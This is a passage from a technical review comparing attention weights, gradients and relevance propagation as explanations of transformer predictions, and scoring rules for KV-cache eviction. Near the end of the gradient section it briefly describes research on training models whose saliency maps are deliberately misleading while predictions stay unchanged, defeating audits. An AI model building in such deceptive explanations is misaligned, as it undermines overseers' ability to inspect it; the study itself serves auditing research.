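A softer test keeps each token at random, with a probability equal to its saliency score. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that an existing version of this test favoured methods with high average scores, because these methods kept more of the text. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 tokens on average, attention kept 17 and gradient methods kept 18 to 21. In the test of whether the kept tokens preserve the output,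 random scores got 0.132, compared with 0.052 for attention and 0.086 for gradient times input. To correct this, they raise each method's scores to a power chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of tokens. They concede that the altered inputs may still differ from natural text.

### The argument for saliency methods

Bastings and Filippova (2020) begin by asking who wants the explanation and why. In most of the papers they reviewed, the implied user is a model developer who wants to know which input words mattered most to a prediction. Gradients, ablation and related methods are designed to answer that question. They usually cover the whole computation, from the input embeddings to the output, whereas an attention weight describes only one step. Bastings and Filippova also find it ironic that researchers judge attention by its agreement with gradients, because if gradients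 are good enough to serve as the standard, a developer could use them instead.

They limit the claim. They still consider what attention does inside a model a proper research goal, and they say attention may suit other users, citing work by Strout and colleagues in which attention trained on human guidance helped people finish a task faster. They don't endorse a particular saliency method, and they grant that a list of word scores explains a deep network only in a narrow sense.

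Gradients reflect more of the model's computation than attention weights do, but they don't necessarily summarise it more accurately, because the linear approximation behind a gradient may be poor in a deep model.

### Raw attention and gradients in language models

Huang and Chan compared the methods on instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, two language models that generate text from left to right. They took attention scores from the last layer. In one test, they removed tokens in steps of 5 percent and recorded how often the predicted class flipped. The table gives the area under the resulting curve, where higher is better. IMDb and SST-2 are sentiment tasks, and BoolQ asks yes-or-no questions about a passage.

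| | Llama, IMDb | Llama, SST-2 | Llama, BoolQ | Mistral, IMDb | Mistral, SST-2 | Mistral, BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.257 | 0.331 | 0.239 | 0.272 | 0.355 | 0.278 |
| Plain gradient | 0.168 | 0.274 | 0.296 | 0.190 | 0.283 | 0.306 |
| Gradient times input | 0.193 | 0.306 | 0.296 | 0.195 | 0.284 | 0.302 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.169 | 0.282 | 0.285 | 0.173 | 0.301 | 0.281 |
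| Random | 0.177 | 0.287 | 0.229 | 0.189 | 0.290 | 0.234 |

Attention did best on sentiment, where the gradient methods were close to random and sometimes worse. On BoolQ the gradient methods did best, and attention in Llama was barely better than random. This may be because answering a question about a passage requires combining information from different words in earlier layers, which last-layer attention doesn't show.

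The reverse test, which adds tokens back from the top of the ranking, had the same winners, but gradients did relatively better. With Llama on IMDb, the area under the flip curve (lower is better) was 0.085 for attention, 0.129 for gradient times input and 0.172 for random scores. On BoolQ, it was 0.189 for attention and 0.101 for gradient times input. A developer who tried only one task or one direction of the test could have firmly concluded that attention was better, or that gradients were.

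In the corrected soft test, averaged over these three tasks and two text-generation tasks, again no method consistently scored best. When the test kept the important tokens, attention scored 0.493 and 0.461 on the two models, against 0.504 and 0.467 for gradient times input. When it removed them, attention scored 0.768 and 0.507, against 0.878 and 0.493 for gradient times input and 0.779 and 0.499 for random scores. On the larger Llama-3.1-70B, attention beat gradient times input in both versions (0.619 to 0.595 and 0.416 to 0.372). Huang and Chan also observed that the methods generally beat random scores only when the target share of tokens was above one half.

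Speech-to-text models typically use an encoder to process the sound and a decoder to write the text, with cross-attention passing information from one to the other. Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, compared cross-attention weights with saliency maps in models of several sizes. The agreement was moderate, and it improved when they combined heads and layers. Cross-attention captured about 50 percent of the relevance of the input sound and, at best, 52 to 75 percent of the saliency of the encoder's representations, so mixing inside the encoder can account for only part of the gap. These percentages measure agreement with saliency maps, so their reliability depends on how accurate the maps are.

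### Learning which heads to use

Averaging all the heads may discard useful information. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a question about a kicker's shortest field goal, which the language model Phi-3.5-mini answered from a match report. One head in layer 19 put high weights on 27, 21 and 25, the three distances in the answer, while two other heads favoured unrelated words. Their method, Attribution with Attention or AT2, learns how much to rely on each head:

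$$\tau_i = \sum_{\ell, h} \theta_{\ell h}\, A_{\ell h}(s_i)$$

Here $A_{\ell h}(s_i)$ is the total attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to the tokens of source $s_i$, averaged over the generated tokens. Each head has a single coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$, which is the same for every text.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained the coefficients on ablations of 2,000 examples. They ablated each example 32 times, removing each source with a probability of one half. They then adjusted the coefficients so that the summed scores of the remaining sources correlated as strongly as possible with the logit of the output's measured probability. The logit maps probabilities onto the whole number line. All heads started with equal coefficients, so training began from averaged attention. The 64,000 forward passes are needed only once, and scoring a new text afterwards takes less time than one forward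 pass.

The tests of AT2 covered two kinds of attribution. For Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, they traced answers back to a supplied context, using news summaries and three question-answering datasets (HotpotQA, Natural Questions and MS MARCO). For a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, they traced the final answer back to the model's written reasoning and any supplied context. AT2 consistently beat both averaged attention and gradient size on the top-5 drop and the LDS. It performed about as well as a separate linear model fitted to each text from many ablations. Averaged attention did especially poorly on Phi-3.5-mini. Because AT2 did better there, that model's attention weights must have contained useful information that averaging hid. Coefficients learned from a general instruction dataset worked about as well as those learned from the task itself.

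For 4,000 HotpotQA questions, Cohen-Wang and colleagues also removed the passages with the lowest AT2 scores and asked the model again. This improved the answers more than choosing the passages by averaged attention or by a linear model fitted to 32 ablations per question.

This comparison favours AT2 in two ways. Unlike the gradient method, AT2 learns from the same kind of ablation that the tests measure. The gradient baseline is also a simple sum of absolute derivatives, which has no sign and doesn't account for the actual input.

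*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2026) used stronger baselines and applied the same idea to models that reason in text about an image, scoring regions of the image instead of words. Its linear estimator also has one coefficient per head and learns from 2,000 examples with 32 ablations each. The table gives averages over five types of task for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, one of the four models. AttnLRP sends relevance backwards from the output to the input, and token activation maps use the model's intermediate activations.

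| | LDS | Top-5 drop |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| Averaged attention | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Input gradient | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| AttnLRP | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Token activation maps | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| Learned combination of heads | 0.72 | 1.00 |

Averaged attention performed much closer to random scores than to gradients, but a learned combination of the same weights matched the best method. The LDS of 0.31 for random scores looks surprisingly high. This is likely because positive scores have a larger sum when more of the image remains, which already predicts a higher probability.

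In Kang and colleagues' models, the coefficients depended partly on the task. An estimator trained on one type of task had an LDS of 0.70 to 0.74 on that type but only 0.53 to 0.65 on the others. Training on a mixture of tasks restored full performance. A developer who uses learned coefficients on a new kind of input should therefore check them against new ablations.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues name two limits that no choice of coefficients can remove. The scores don't capture interactions between sources, and attention contributes to the model's whole prediction, not just the word it finally produces.

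In *Learning to Explain*, Mihaila (2026) trains a small neural network called ExpNet to turn attention patterns into token scores. The best of thirteen other methods trailed ExpNet's F1 score by 13.9 percent on sentiment, 24.8 percent on grammatical acceptability and 19.4 percent on hate speech. ExpNet kept its lead when Mihaila trained it on two of the datasets and tested it on the third. On AUROC, a measure of ranking quality, it was clearly strongest only on sentiment. *Learning to Explain* presents the results as "human-aligned explanations", so they are evidence of plausibility. Unlike the AT2 results, they don't show that the highlighted words drove the model's output.

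### Multiplying attention by its gradient

Another way to improve attention is to multiply each weight by the derivative of the output with respect to it. Eggen and colleagues justify this by a first-order approximation. If $f$ depends on the weights $a_{ij}$ of one head, then

$$f \approx \sum_{i,j} a_{ij}\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_{ij}}$$

up to a constant, so each product estimates how much one weight adds to the output. In the one-head model, the product is exactly the contribution $\alpha_j\, w \cdot v_j$.

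Grad-SAM averages the positive products over all layers and heads. A method that Chefer, Gur and Wolf introduced in 2021 combines the products with the idea behind attention rollout. At each layer, it averages the positive products over the heads and updates a table $R$ of the influence of each input token on each position:

$$\bar{A} = \frac{1}{H} \sum_h \max\left(0,\; A_h \odot \frac{\partial f}{\partial A_h}\right), \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar{A} R$$

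$A_h$ is the matrix of weights in head $h$, $H$ is the number of heads, and $R$ starts as the identity matrix, in which each token influences only its own position. Unlike rollout, this method gives a result that depends on which output the user wants to explain. An earlier method by the same three researchers uses a relevance score for each weight instead of the weight itself. Both Grad-SAM and the update above discard evidence against the output, so the third token in the three-token example would score 0 instead of −0.20.

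Eggen and colleagues tested products of attention and gradients on BERT models for sentiment and news topics. Attention alone did notably worse than methods that included gradients, on F1, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. A score that used only the classification token's row of products came close to SHAP, which needs many forward passes. They derive this score as a Shapley value, but the quantity it divides among the tokens is already a plain sum over tokens, so the Shapley values are just the original products on a different scale. The good result therefore supports multiplying attention by gradients but doesn't show that the Shapley calculation helps.

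Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, is a hybrid for models that generate text. For token $i$ in one layer, it computes

$$H_i = \max\left(0,\; \lambda_i\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial o} \cdot v_i\right)$$

where $o$ is the output of the attention step. In place of the softmax weight, $\lambda_i$ is the match between query and key, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. This spreads the scores over more tokens. Grad-ELLM had the best average on the soft test that removes important tokens, at 0.919 and 0.520 on the two smaller models. On the test that keeps them, it scored 0.487 and 0.454, slightly below plain attention. Huang and Chan also chose the number of layers for each dataset and model by performance on these same metrics, which gives their method an advantage. The evidence that Grad-ELLM improves on attention is therefore weaker than the best averages suggest.

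### Sending relevance backwards through attention

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, replaces the derivative with a rule for dividing up the output. It starts with the output score as the total relevance, then moves back one layer at a time. In the simplest version, without bias terms, unit $i$ receives

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i W_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k W_{kj}}\, R_j$$

where $a_i$ is the unit's activation and $W_{ij}$ is its connection to unit $j$ in the next layer. If two inputs contribute 3 and 1 to a unit with a relevance of 8, they receive 6 and 2. The total stays the same from layer to layer, and the relevance that arrives at each token is its saliency score.

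Attention makes relevance harder to divide because a head multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, the attention weights and the value vectors. One solution is to treat the attention weights as fixed and send all the relevance through the value vectors. AttnLRP (2024) also sends relevance through the softmax and the product of queries and keys. Choosing between these methods is the same as choosing whether to keep the softmax term in the one-head gradient.

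*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares these approaches on ViT-B/16, an image classifier. It introduces a version of LRP that treats the attention weights as fixed and adds controls over how sharply relevance concentrates. The main measure was localisation, the share of positive relevance that falls inside the object's outline. Localisation was 0.711 when relevance passed only through the values and 0.624 when the full gradient replaced that rule inside the attention blocks.

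The ranking was different in the deletion test, which removes the highest-scoring parts of the image first. The table gives results on 565 test images, except for the last column, which uses 200 of them.

| | Localisation (higher is better) | Class score during removal (lower is better) | Instability of the map (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.411 | 8.08 | 1.290 |
| Gradient averaged over 50 noisy copies | 0.517 | 7.02 | 0.597 |
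| Chefer and colleagues' attention times gradient | 0.533 | 7.62 | 0.525 |
| AttnLRP | 0.644 | 6.43 | 0.456 |
| Relevance through values only | 0.711 | 7.48 | 0.729 |

AttnLRP was better than the value-only method at identifying the parts of the image that the classifier depended on. Choosing the value-only method's settings for deletion performance instead of localisation improved its deletion score to 6.78, still behind AttnLRP. A classifier may use the water around a boat as well as the boat, but a map that leaves out the water can still score well on localisation. The localisation gain from ignoring the softmax path is therefore a gain in agreement with human outlines. The two methods also differ in other rules, so the deletion scores don't isolate the effect of that path.

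### Scores with the wrong sign

Liu and colleagues tested directly whether a high score means that a token supports the prediction. Take the token $x^*$ with the largest score in absolute value, replace it, and measure the fall in the model's confidence, $\Delta C$. The method commits a violation if the score and the fall have opposite signs:

$$\text{violation} = 1 \quad \text{if} \quad \text{sign}\big(w(x^*)\, \Delta C\big) < 0$$

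Here $w(x^*)$ is the saliency score. A positive score is a violation if removing the token makes the model more confident. Liu and colleagues ran the test on nine methods and eight model architectures, including recurrent and convolutional text classifiers and two transformers that answer questions about images. They also split the gradient into its sign and size to isolate its role.

| Share of violations | Yelp reviews | News topics | Questions about images |
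|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Attention times gradient | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Attention times size of gradient | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Attention times sign of gradient | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |

The token with the highest raw attention counted against the prediction in 28 to 40 percent of cases. Multiplying attention by the full gradient nearly eliminated these cases. Weighting attention by the length of the value vectors did not, and was among the worst performers, because those scores, like raw attention, are never negative. In one negative restaurant review, raw attention and the length-weighted version both gave positive scores to "good service" as well as to "horrible garbage".

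A heatmap doesn't show which kind of importance it measures, and most readers will take a dark word as a reason for the prediction. This makes the violations a problem even if attention weights were only meant to measure importance. The standard metrics also didn't detect the problem. On two image-question models, raw attention had a violation rate of about 40 percent and still did as well as or better than attention times gradient on sufficiency and on a deletion test.

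No method passed in every setting. Integrated gradients had a violation rate of 4 percent on one image-question model and 23 percent on a convolutional text classifier. Violations became more common for almost all methods as Liu and colleagues added layers, and attention times gradient had a violation rate 14 percent higher on transformers than on simpler models, so its near-perfect scores may not hold for large language models.

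### Where gradients fail

Saturation, in which the gradient vanishes where the function is flat, also occurs inside attention. Suppose a head gives one token a weight of 0.99 and another 0.01, and that $w \cdot v$ is 1 for the first and −1 for the second. The score is 0.98. Removing the first token lowers the score by 1.98, to −1, but the derivative with respect to the first token's scaled dot product is only $0.99 \times (1 - 0.98) \approx 0.02$. The softmax term of the gradient is smallest when attention is most concentrated on one token. The value term still gives the first token credit, but the gradient almost entirely misses the token's role in keeping attention away from the second one. Integrated gradients can reduce this error.

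*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* argues that linear approximations in general fail to capture how models generate text from left to right. Its method adds second derivatives, which measure how the gradient changes.

Gradients are also noisy. For ViT-B/16, small changes to the image altered the plain gradient map more than the map from any other method in the table. Averaging the gradient over 50 noisy copies of the image cut this instability by more than half and improved the deletion score from 8.08 to 7.02. Much of the detail in a single gradient map therefore has little to do with which parts of the image matter.

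A saliency map may not even depend on what the model has learned. One check replaces the trained parameters with random ones, layer by layer, and compares the maps before and after. *Playing the Network Backward* reports that on ViT-B/16, maps from the standard version of its own method still had a rank correlation of 0.454 with the originals after every layer was randomized. Part of each map must therefore come from the image and the architecture. The method uses a relevance rule rather than the plain gradient, but the result shows that a backward pass through the whole network doesn't guarantee faithfulness.

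*Order in the Court* showed that attribution methods also disagree with one another on DistilBERT, so they can't all be accurate measures of the same thing. This weakens Bastings and Filippova's advice to use a saliency method instead of attention, because developers must still choose which one to use, and the best choice depends on the task and the model.

Developers can also train a model to have misleading gradients, much as Pruthi and colleagues trained models to have misleading attention. This is possible because a tiny change to a function's output can greatly change its derivative. For example, adding $0.001 \sin(10{,}000\,x)$ changes the output by at most 0.001 but the derivative by up to 10. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020), Wang, Tuyls and colleagues merged a normal model with a second network trained to have large gradients on chosen words while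 barely affecting the predictions. The merged model gave essentially the same answers, but its saliency maps could highlight stop words such as "the" and "of". The attack worked on text classification, sentence inference and question answering. An auditor who can't trust the developer is therefore no safer using gradient maps than attention maps.

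## Dropping cached tokens as a test of importance

Developers of language models also run a kind of deletion test when they try to save memory. Zhang, Gurses and colleagues (2026) calculate in *DropKV* that caching 128,000 tokens in Phi-3-mini, a small language model, takes about 48 gigabytes, while the model's own parameters take about 7. Cache eviction permanently deletes the keys and values of the tokens that a scoring rule ranks lowest. The rule has to predict which tokens the model will need for text it has not yet written, and the model's answers get worse if the predictions are bad. Most rules use attention weights and some add value vectors, so their benchmark results are evidence about how well both indicate a token's importance.

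### What eviction tests

The tests in the previous section removed tokens before the model read the text. Eviction usually happens after the model has read the prompt, when the vectors of later tokens may already contain information from the dropped token. A harmless eviction is therefore weak evidence that a token didn't matter. For example, information about a name in the first sentence may have spread to positions throughout a document, in which case dropping the name's cache entry would barely affect the answer, even if the name determined it.

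Eviction rules also have to work for many predictions at once. A token that helps a little with every later word can outrank one that determines a single word, and none of the rules below depends on which word the model goes on to write. A rule can therefore work very well without explaining any particular answer.

Most of the studies use the benchmarks LongBench, RULER or both. LongBench has 16 English tasks, including question answering, summarization and code completion. RULER consists mainly of artificial tasks, such as finding planted facts in a long text. Both give scores out of 100.

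### The scoring rules

H2O, an influential method from 2023, adds up all the attention that a token has received:

$$S_j = \sum_{i \ge j} a_{ij}$$

H2O keeps the tokens that have received the most total attention, along with the most recent tokens. The total favours early tokens because more positions can attend to them. Later methods count attention from fewer positions. Scissorhands counts it from a window of recent tokens, SnapKV from a window at the end of the prompt, and TOVA from only the latest token.

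Guo, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2024), in *Attention Score is not All You Need for Token Importance Indicator*, multiply the attention score by the size of the value vector. Their method, VATP, measures size by the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the vector's components:

$$I_j = S_j\, \lVert v_j \rVert_1$$

This is a form of value-weighted attention, and it handles attention sinks poorly. In most heads of LLaMA2-7B-chat, from the third layer on, two sink tokens near the start of the text have value vectors close to zero. VATP would rank them low, but evicting them would shift a large amount of attention onto the remaining tokens. Guo and colleagues therefore always keep the first few tokens.

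CAOTE, by Goel, Park and colleagues (2025), instead scores a token by the size of the change in the head's output when that token disappears, using the removal formula for a single head:

$$c_j = \frac{\alpha_j}{1-\alpha_j}\, \lVert o - v_j \rVert_2$$

In the earlier example, a sink has a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0.1, and a word has a weight of 0.1 and a value of 2. Value-weighted attention ranks the sink lower and drops it, so the output jumps from 0.29 to 2. CAOTE gives the sink 1.71 and the word 0.19, so it drops the word, and the output only falls to 0.1. CAOTE therefore needs no special exception to keep the sink. Its scores would mislead as a saliency map, however, because the word supplied more of the output and should rank above the sink.

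CAOTE's formula is exact for one token and one query. To combine it with H2O, Goel and colleagues replace $\alpha_j$ with rescaled accumulated attention, and the result is then only an approximation. Evicting several tokens at once adds another complication. For a set $D$ of dropped tokens, Zhang and colleagues give the change in output as

$$\Delta(D) = \frac{\sum_{j \in D} \alpha_j\,(o - v_j)}{1 - \sum_{j \in D} \alpha_j}$$

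The effects can partly cancel. In the earlier three-token example, removing the second token lowers the score by 0.54 and removing the third raises it by 0.23, while removing both lowers it by 0.27. No known algorithm finds the best set quickly in every case, so DropKV scores each token separately. This seems to lose little, since on groups of tokens small enough to check every possible set, DropKV's choice typically produced an error at most 1.16 times the smallest possible.

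Chitty-Venkata, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *PagedEviction*, use no attention weights at all:

$$S_j = \frac{\lVert v_j \rVert_2}{\lVert k_j \rVert_2}$$

The score uses the length of a token's key instead of its attention weight, because earlier work had found that tokens with short keys tend to receive more attention. The score doesn't depend on any query, so it stays the same whatever question follows.

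### Gains from value vectors

Guo and colleagues tested VATP on 16 LongBench tasks with half the cache, using LLaMA2-7B-chat and Vicuna-7B. VATP beat H2O on 12 tasks with each model, and beat Scissorhands on 13 with LLaMA2 and 14 with Vicuna. Its average gain over H2O was only 0.4 points on LLaMA2 and 1.1 on Vicuna, but H2O had lost little from the smaller cache. VATP recovered about half of that loss on LLaMA2 and about three quarters on Vicuna.

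CAOTE's gains depended heavily on the rule it modified. The table shows average LongBench scores for Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 49.20 with the full cache.

| | 2,048 tokens kept, attention only | 2,048 tokens kept, with CAOTE | 4,096 tokens kept, attention only | 4,096 tokens kept, with CAOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H2O | 16.89 | 33.31 | 26.37 | 40.42 |
| TOVA | 37.52 | 38.19 | 41.49 | 42.24 |
| SnapKV | 39.60 | 40.05 | 45.18 | 45.34 |

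H2O alone failed outright on some tasks. With the smaller cache, it scored 2.17 on summaries of government reports, and adding CAOTE to it raised the score to 29.57. Goel and colleagues fed the prompt in blocks of 128 tokens and evicted tokens as they went, so the early evictions were based on only part of the text. Adding CAOTE to the stronger rules raised scores by less than a point.

A faster version of the score replaces the head's output $o$ with the plain average of the cached value vectors. With SnapKV, it reached 40.73 and 45.75, slightly better than the exact version, so the gain doesn't seem to come from the formula being exact. It may be enough to know that a token's value vector is unusual.

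Value vectors also help eviction rules that use no attention weights. With 1,024 tokens kept, PagedEviction scored about 23.6 on news summaries by Llama-3.2-3B, compared with 22.5 for a rule based on key length alone and 24.5 for the full cache. This comparison nearly isolates the effect of the value norm, but PagedEviction also evicts tokens in blocks during generation, while the other rule evicts them one at a time. Chitty-Venkata and colleagues did not compare PagedEviction with H2O or SnapKV.

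*A Shared Future-Attention Direction in Key Space for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) reports the largest effect. Its method, FAS-KV, combines the norm of the value vector with a direction in key space that predicts future attention. FAS-KV scored 77.95 on RULER, or 81.56 with an added component. The value norm alone scored 75.96, and FAS-KV without the value norm scored 58.22.

The two parts of FAS-KV, the value norm and the direction, did well on different tasks. With 70 percent of Qwen3-8B's cache dropped, the value norm alone scored 71.2 on one task of retrieving a planted item, while the direction alone scored 0.4. On a task of listing the most common words in a text, the direction scored 92.6 and the value norm 82.0. Planted items are often rare strings, and Kobayashi and colleagues had found that rarer words have longer transformed vectors in BERT. Part of the value norm's success may therefore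 come from marking unusual tokens, whether or not the model later uses them.

### Results that favour attention alone

In *KVCompose*, Akulov, Sana and colleagues (2025) score a token by the largest attention weight it receives from any position, then average over heads. They found that value norms can differ by a factor of nearly 100 between tokens, but multiplying the weights by the value norm, before or after the output projection, improved Qwen models modestly in some settings and made Llama-3.1-8B clearly worse. This test used a tenth of a RULER dataset with texts of up to 4,096 tokens.

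KVCompose kept attention as its only measure of a token's importance. It could remove 79.8 percent of the cache on average before accuracy fell by a fifth, compared with 61.1 percent for TOVA. But KVCompose also divides the cache among layers differently, so its lead is not evidence that its attention score is better.

*DepthKV* (Dehghanighobadi and Fischer, 2026) compares H2O with and without VATP's value norm when 60 percent of the cache is removed. It also tests dividing the cache unequally among layers, according to how stable each layer's vectors are when random words are dropped from the input.

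| | Attention only | Attention times value norm | Attention only, unequal layers | Full cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B, summaries of arXiv papers | 26.75 | 26.84 | 29.75 | 39.09 |
| Gemma-7B, summaries of government reports | 26.76 | 27.03 | 28.43 | 37.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HotpotQA | 47 | 46 | 67 | 72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Qasper | 54 | 58 | 60 | 65 |

The summary scores measure word overlap with a reference, and the other scores are percentages of answers that match exactly. The value norm made almost no difference except on Qasper, where the four-point gap corresponds to four questions out of 100. The division among layers mattered much more, especially on HotpotQA.

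### Possible reasons for the disagreement

Layer budgets may explain the poor result in KVCompose, which ranks the scores from all layers together to decide how much cache each layer gets. If value vectors are longer in some layers than in others, multiplying by their length moves cache to those layers, whether or not their tokens are more useful. VATP applies the value norm without changing how the cache is divided among layers. Dehghanighobadi and Fischer's results show that layer budgets can have a large effect, but Akulov and colleagues' experiment does not separate this effect from that of choosing different tokens.

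Another possible explanation is that KVCompose dropped the attention sinks. Sinks have short value vectors, so multiplying by the length of those vectors lowers their scores. VATP protects the first tokens and CAOTE's formula gives sinks high scores, but KVCompose's scoring formula has no such exception. However, losing the sinks would hurt any model with strong sinks, so this doesn't readily explain why some Qwen models improved.

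Averaging can also hide a real benefit of using the value norm. Each value vector belongs to a particular head, but Dehghanighobadi and Fischer combined attention across heads before multiplying by the norm, so the weights no longer matched the vectors they apply to. Other methods, including DropKV, give each token the highest score among its neighbours, which helps to keep phrases together. As a result, correcting one token's score often doesn't change which tokens stay in the cache.

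*When Does Value-Aware KV Eviction Help?* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) directly tested the role of the starting rule. The study kept SnapKV's setup fixed and replaced only the ranking score with a removal score similar to CAOTE's but computed for blocks of tokens. It covered 96 combinations of 16 LongBench tasks, three models and two cache sizes (5 and 10 percent). The new score improved the result in 72.6 percent of the combinations where SnapKV had done worse than the full cache, and in 32.4 percent of the others.

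This pattern suggests that value vectors help mainly when selection by attention alone has dropped useful tokens. Chance could explain part of the pattern, because each combination had only 100 examples, and a SnapKV result that is low by luck will probably rise after any change. Zhang and colleagues partly address this concern by showing that the gain disappeared when they removed the value vectors from the new score.

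Even where SnapKV had lost accuracy, the effect depended on the task. Tasks with largely independent pieces of evidence gained an average of 0.69 points, while tasks where pieces depend on one another, as in code or structured records, lost an average of 0.59. A method that scores each piece separately can keep one half of a necessary pair and drop the other.

They also found that competing rules mostly keep the same tokens. Exchanging only the entries near the cutoff recovered most of the accuracy gap between H2O and SnapKV. Benchmark results therefore test the ranking near the cutoff but provide little evidence about the order of the top tokens, which is what a saliency map displays. In the comparisons with a strong starting rule, using value vectors typically adds a point or less, which is too little to establish how well they measure importance in general.

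### The direction of the lost values

Multiplying by a norm ignores which way a value vector points. Li, Li and Lan (2026), in *MOMENTKV*, show how much this can matter. Let $m$ be the share of attention that the full model gives to the dropped tokens. Let $o_{\text{kept}}$ and $o_{\text{dropped}}$ be the outputs that the head would compute from each group alone, with its weights rescaled to sum to 1. The error from eviction is then

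$$o - o_{\text{kept}} = m\,(o_{\text{dropped}} - o_{\text{kept}})$$

They measured both factors in LLaMA-3-8B, using H2O to keep 128 of 4,096 tokens. The dropped tokens had received less than 8 percent of the attention on average, but the two outputs were almost at right angles in every layer. The average error was more than 20 percent of the length of the full output, and it exceeded 60 percent in the first layers.

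If the kept and dropped tokens' outputs had equal length, a share of 8 percent would give an error of only about 12 percent, so the dropped tokens' output was probably longer. Sinks could cause this difference, because they stay in the cache and take much of the weight but have short value vectors. Whatever the cause, the attention weights alone substantially understated the dropped tokens' contribution.

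MomentKV adds back an estimate of the missing output. For each head, it stores the number $n$ of dropped tokens, the averages of their keys and values, and a matrix $C$ that records how their keys and values vary together. For a new query $q$, the estimate is

$$\hat{o}_{\text{dropped}} = \bar{v} + \frac{1}{n\sqrt{d_k}}\, C q$$

where $\bar{v}$ is the average dropped value vector. The method also uses the summary to choose what to evict. It multiplies a token's attention weight by the distance between its actual value vector and the one the summary would predict from its key, and drops the token with the lowest product.

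With 128 tokens kept, Llama-3.1-8B scored 43.21 on LongBench under SnapKV. MomentKV's eviction score alone raised this to 43.78, and restoring the missing output alone raised it to 45.62. Together they reached 46.38, compared with 49.29 for the full cache. Most of the improvement came from repairing the output rather than ranking the tokens better, so MomentKV's success only weakly supports its eviction score as a measure of importance. With 1,024 tokens kept, MomentKV's lead over the best competing methods shrank to 0.59 points.

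### Predicting what later text will use

Kim and Park tested whether scores computed at one point in a text predict which cached tokens receive attention later. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a score based on Personalized PageRank, a variant of a method for ranking web pages, predicted this more accurately than attention from the current position. The score follows attention links over several steps. Like attention rollout, it credits indirect links, but it follows them between tokens within a layer rather than from layer to layer. Evicting tokens by this score also changed the model's output probabilities less than evicting them by current attention.

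The full method, PRKV, multiplies the result by the length of the value vector. Expected Attention, a rival method, estimates the attention from future queries and also uses this length. The table shows scores for Qwen3-8B with three quarters of the cache removed.

| | LongBench | RULER, 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 47.27 | 95.37 |
| SnapKV | 41.90 | 36.19 |
| TOVA | 41.91 | 62.60 |
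| Expected Attention | 45.42 | 71.00 |
| PRKV | 46.26 | 72.16 |

The two methods that estimate future use did best. Both also include value vectors, but the comparison does not show how much these contributed. Even PRKV scored nearly a quarter lower on RULER than the full cache did.

A larger improvement came from letting the scoring rule use the question. Akulov and colleagues tested SnapKV with and without access to the question and averaged its accuracy over many cache sizes. With access, average accuracy rose from 60.4 to 82.2 for Qwen3-14B and from 61.4 to 81.8 for Llama-3.1-8B. Much of a token's importance therefore depends on the question, which a score computed from the text alone cannot take into account.

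Eviction sometimes improves a model's answers. When Kim and Park removed half of Qwen3-8B's cache with PRKV, its LongBench score rose from 47.27 to 48.92, perhaps because some dropped tokens had distracted the model. An eviction rule should drop distracting tokens, even though a faithful saliency map of the original answer should highlight them.

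## What each signal costs to compute

A transformer computes attention weights whenever it runs, but the software that runs current models discards them almost immediately, so reading them takes extra work. This weakens the case for accepting less accurate scores from attention weights to save computation. Value vectors are easier to get because they stay in the KV cache.

### Fused attention kernels

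A GPU has a large main memory and a small on-chip memory that is about ten times faster. In standard attention, the GPU writes the whole matrix of weights to main memory, then reads it back to multiply it by the value vectors. Moving these numbers takes longer than computing them. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) avoids the transfer with a fused kernel, a single GPU program that performs every step of attention on small blocks of the text.

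For each query, the kernel goes through the keys and values block by block. It keeps the largest scaled dot product so far, $m$, a running sum of exponentials, $\ell$, and an unfinished output, $O$. If $s_j$ is the scaled dot product with token $j$, a new block $J$ changes them as follows:

$$m' = \max\left(m, \max_{j \in J} s_j\right), \qquad \ell \leftarrow e^{m-m'} \ell + \sum_{j \in J} e^{s_j - m'}, \qquad O \leftarrow e^{m-m'} O + \sum_{j \in J} e^{s_j - m'} v_j$$

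The new maximum $m'$ then replaces $m$. After the last block, $O/\ell$ equals the output of standard attention. The weight of token $j$ is $e^{s_j - m}/\ell$, but $\ell$ reaches its final value only at the last block, and by then the kernel has discarded the earlier dot products.

In a test using GPT-2 medium's dimensions and 1,024-token texts, FlashAttention cut the time for a forward and backward pass through attention from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. It did 13 percent more arithmetic but moved only 4.4 gigabytes to and from main memory instead of 40.3. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) reports that kernels of this type are now the default in vLLM and SGLang, two programs for running language models. It also reports that, of the internal values used by the interpretability tools it surveys, attention weights are the only ones that a forward pass doesn't already write to memory.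 FlashAttention-4, a version for newer GPUs described in *AVO* (2026), still computes attention block by block with a running softmax.

The kernel does store one number per query, the logarithm of the softmax denominator, $L_i = m + \log \ell$. With it, a later program can recover any weight from a single dot product:

$$a_{ij} = \exp(s_{ij} - L_i)$$

In the first softmax example, the scaled dot products are 2, 1 and 0, so $L$ is about 2.41 and $\exp(1 - 2.41)$ recovers the second weight, 0.24.

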